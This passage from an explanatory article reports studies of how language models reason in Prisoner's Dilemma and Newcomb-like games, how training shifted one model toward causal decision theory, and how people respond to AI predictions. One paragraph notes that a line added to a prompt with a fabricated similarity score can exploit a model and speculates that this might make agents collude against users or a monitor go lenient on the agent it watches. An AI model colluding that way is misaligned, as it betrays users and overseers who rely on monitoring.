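Defecting answers score higher than cooperating ones by the same margin whatever the mix in the group, so training pushes the model towards defection. A group of all cooperating answers scores higher than a group of all defecting ones, but training only compares answers within a group, so this difference has no effect. Bell and colleagues found a similar trap for value-based learners, and this experiment shows it in a method that adjusts the policy directly.

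After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the 130 attitude questions in the Oesterheld set, 24 answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and only 2 switched the other way. So training on a game changed what the model endorsed in abstract discussion.

Whether Kimi expressed the new view depended on how the question was worded. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 answers. But when asked whether LessWrong, a forum where many people favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi answered "no" all 20 times before training and all 20 times after.

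The experimenters designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that a developer would train a released model on anything so close to a twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Other training with several agents might change a model's choices in the same direction, but nobody has a good estimate of how large the change would be.

### Playing against a similar agent

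In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested what models do, rather than which theory they endorse. They had nine models play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma for points and told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. The researchers instructed the models to maximise their own points.

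When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it did, the models behaved very differently from one another:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.
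- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and not at all at 100%.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, with a slight rise in cooperation.

Each model gave only ten answers at each level, so small differences mean little, but the difference between the six models and GPT-5.4 mini is far too large to be due to chance.

To find out why the models chose as they did, Kundu and colleagues had another model read each chain of thought and mark which of 17 justifications it contained. Maximising the model's own points was a major consideration throughout, while concern for the players' combined score was rare. The argument that similar players will probably make the same decision became more common as the stated similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the chains of thought. The models therefore seem to have cooperated because they expected to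 gain by it. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what drives its choice, but the way the models responded to changes in the payoffs supports this explanation.

Suppose the other player makes the same choice as this one with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2b points on average and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%. The threshold stays the same if the other player sometimes cooperates independently, because that adds the same amount to the value of both options. When Kundu and colleagues gave each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperated, the threshold fell to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began to cooperate nearly all the time at stated similarities between 10% and 30%. With the original payoffs, Gemini switched sharply to cooperating at about 50% when it reasoned for longer.

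Some models interpret the similarity figure differently. In one answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 took 80% similarity to mean that the other player had an 80% chance of making the same choice and a 20% chance of making the opposite one. The expected payoff is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting. Under this interpretation, similarity is equivalent to a predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem, and the same formula gives a threshold for cooperating of 0.5 + 1/(2 × 2) = 75%.

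At 100%, Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini both argued that since the two players reason identically and defecting is better whatever the other does, both players would defect. This is CDT's reasoning, and it is correct that both will defect. Two copies of GPT-5.4 mini are as similar as two agents can be, yet they get 1 point each, because similarity helps only agents that take it into account.

A similarity score is also weaker evidence than a forecast. Newcomb's predictor forecasts the choice the player is about to make. In this game, both players choose at the same time, without anyone forecasting either choice. The score usually comes from how they behaved on other questions, and two models that agree on every exam question can still make different choices about whether to cooperate.

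With more players, similarity must be higher to justify cooperating. If two other players each have an independent 50% chance of making the same choice as a given player, the chance that both do is only 25%. Of the five models that Kundu and colleagues tested, only Gemini still cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity upwards in a three-player game about contributing to a common pool, while Haiku stopped cooperating altogether.

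### Similarity scores that are pure noise

Kundu and colleagues then told the models where the score came from, using ten sources that included a test of expert knowledge, a set of moral dilemmas and Newcomb-like questions. The sources also included sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls as a control, because agreement between two random sequences is no evidence about how anyone will play. The source of the score made little difference overall. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated when the score was high, even if it came from coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the random scores as meaningless, but still sometimes cooperated when those scores were 100%.

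People do something similar. Kundu and colleagues cite research in which people were more helpful to strangers who supposedly shared their birthday. A model's mistake is easy to exploit, though, because anyone who can add a line to its prompt can invent a high similarity score, then defect and take 3 points while the model gets 0. The same trick might persuade agents to collude against their users, or a monitoring model to be lenient with the agent it monitors, but the experiment didn't test either.

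Asking the models to judge similarity themselves wasn't a reliable solution. Kundu and colleagues had five models rate how similar they were to each other. Each model read the other's answers and explanations but didn't see its own. They compared these ratings with scores calculated from the models' answers, usually the share on which the two models agreed. The models then played each other with either the ratings or the calculated scores. They would average 1 point if everyone defected and 2 if everyone cooperated.

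| Source of the similarity score | Average points, calculated score | Average points, models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like questions | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the expert-knowledge test, the models' answers differed so much that the calculated similarity score led them to defect almost every time. When the models rated their own similarity, they gave much higher ratings and cooperated far more. They earned more points this way, but their answers didn't support those ratings, and a model that cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini because it thinks they are alike loses.

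Small changes in wording also affected whether the models cooperated. When the prompt described the players as a certain percentage "different" instead of "similar", Haiku always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. But when the prompt named a source for the similarity score, Haiku cooperated more as the score rose, and its cooperation no longer fell back to zero at the top of the range. A forecaster who had tested Haiku with only one version of the prompt would have been badly wrong about its behavior with the others.

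### People who believe an AI has predicted them

People also respond to a predictor they have little reason to believe in. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 participants. In the first two, participants played Newcomb's problem for real money, with $1 in one box and either $3 or nothing in the second. The experimenters told some participants that an AI had predicted their choice, but not how accurate it was. They told others that a random device had decided what went into the second box.

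In the first study, 41% of participants with the AI took one box, compared with 26% of those with the random device. In the second, the figures were about 43% and 15%. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no significant difference. Overall, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this would raise a 15% rate to about 37%.

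The participants' beliefs don't fully explain their choices. With these prizes, EDT favours one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5 + 1/(2 × 3), or about 67%. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which gives one box an expected value of $1.86 and both boxes $2.14. People who took one box didn't have significantly more confidence in the AI than people who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxing also requires a tendency to act as one expects oneself to act. Some participants may have thought the AI was much more accurate than the average estimate, but it seems unlikely that most one-boxers were following EDT's calculation. One-boxers were more willing to take risks and knew more about AI, so ignorance of the technology isn't a good explanation either.

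People respond similarly when the predictor is human. In the third study, participants imagined situations such as a job interview. They made the choice that corresponds to one-boxing in 27% of cases when an AI had predicted their choice, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction. These answers were hypothetical, like most of those from the models.

The fourth study repeated the game for five rounds and showed participants the prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so the second box was always empty. Participants who took one box every time saw a wrong prediction and earned nothing in every round. One-boxing became less common, but 31% still did it in the last round, twice the rate with a random device in the second study. That comparison is between separate experiments, so it is less reliable than the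 others.

As these participants learned to take both boxes, the AI's prediction came true more often. Its accuracy across both groups rose from 51% to 59%, although it never changed a prediction. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler description is that people noticed the box was empty and stopped choosing it alone. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that the AI was getting better at predicting people.

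None of these studies used a real predictor, which accounts for the financial loss that Naito and Shirado report. In the first two studies, about 43% of participants with the AI took only one box. If the second box is always empty, each of them gets nothing instead of $1, so average earnings are 42.9% lower than if everyone had taken both. If it is always full, each of them gets $3 instead of $4, and average earnings are 10.7% lower. With a predictor that was right 90% of the time about both kinds of player, people who took one box would have averaged $2.70 and people who took both would have averaged $1.30.
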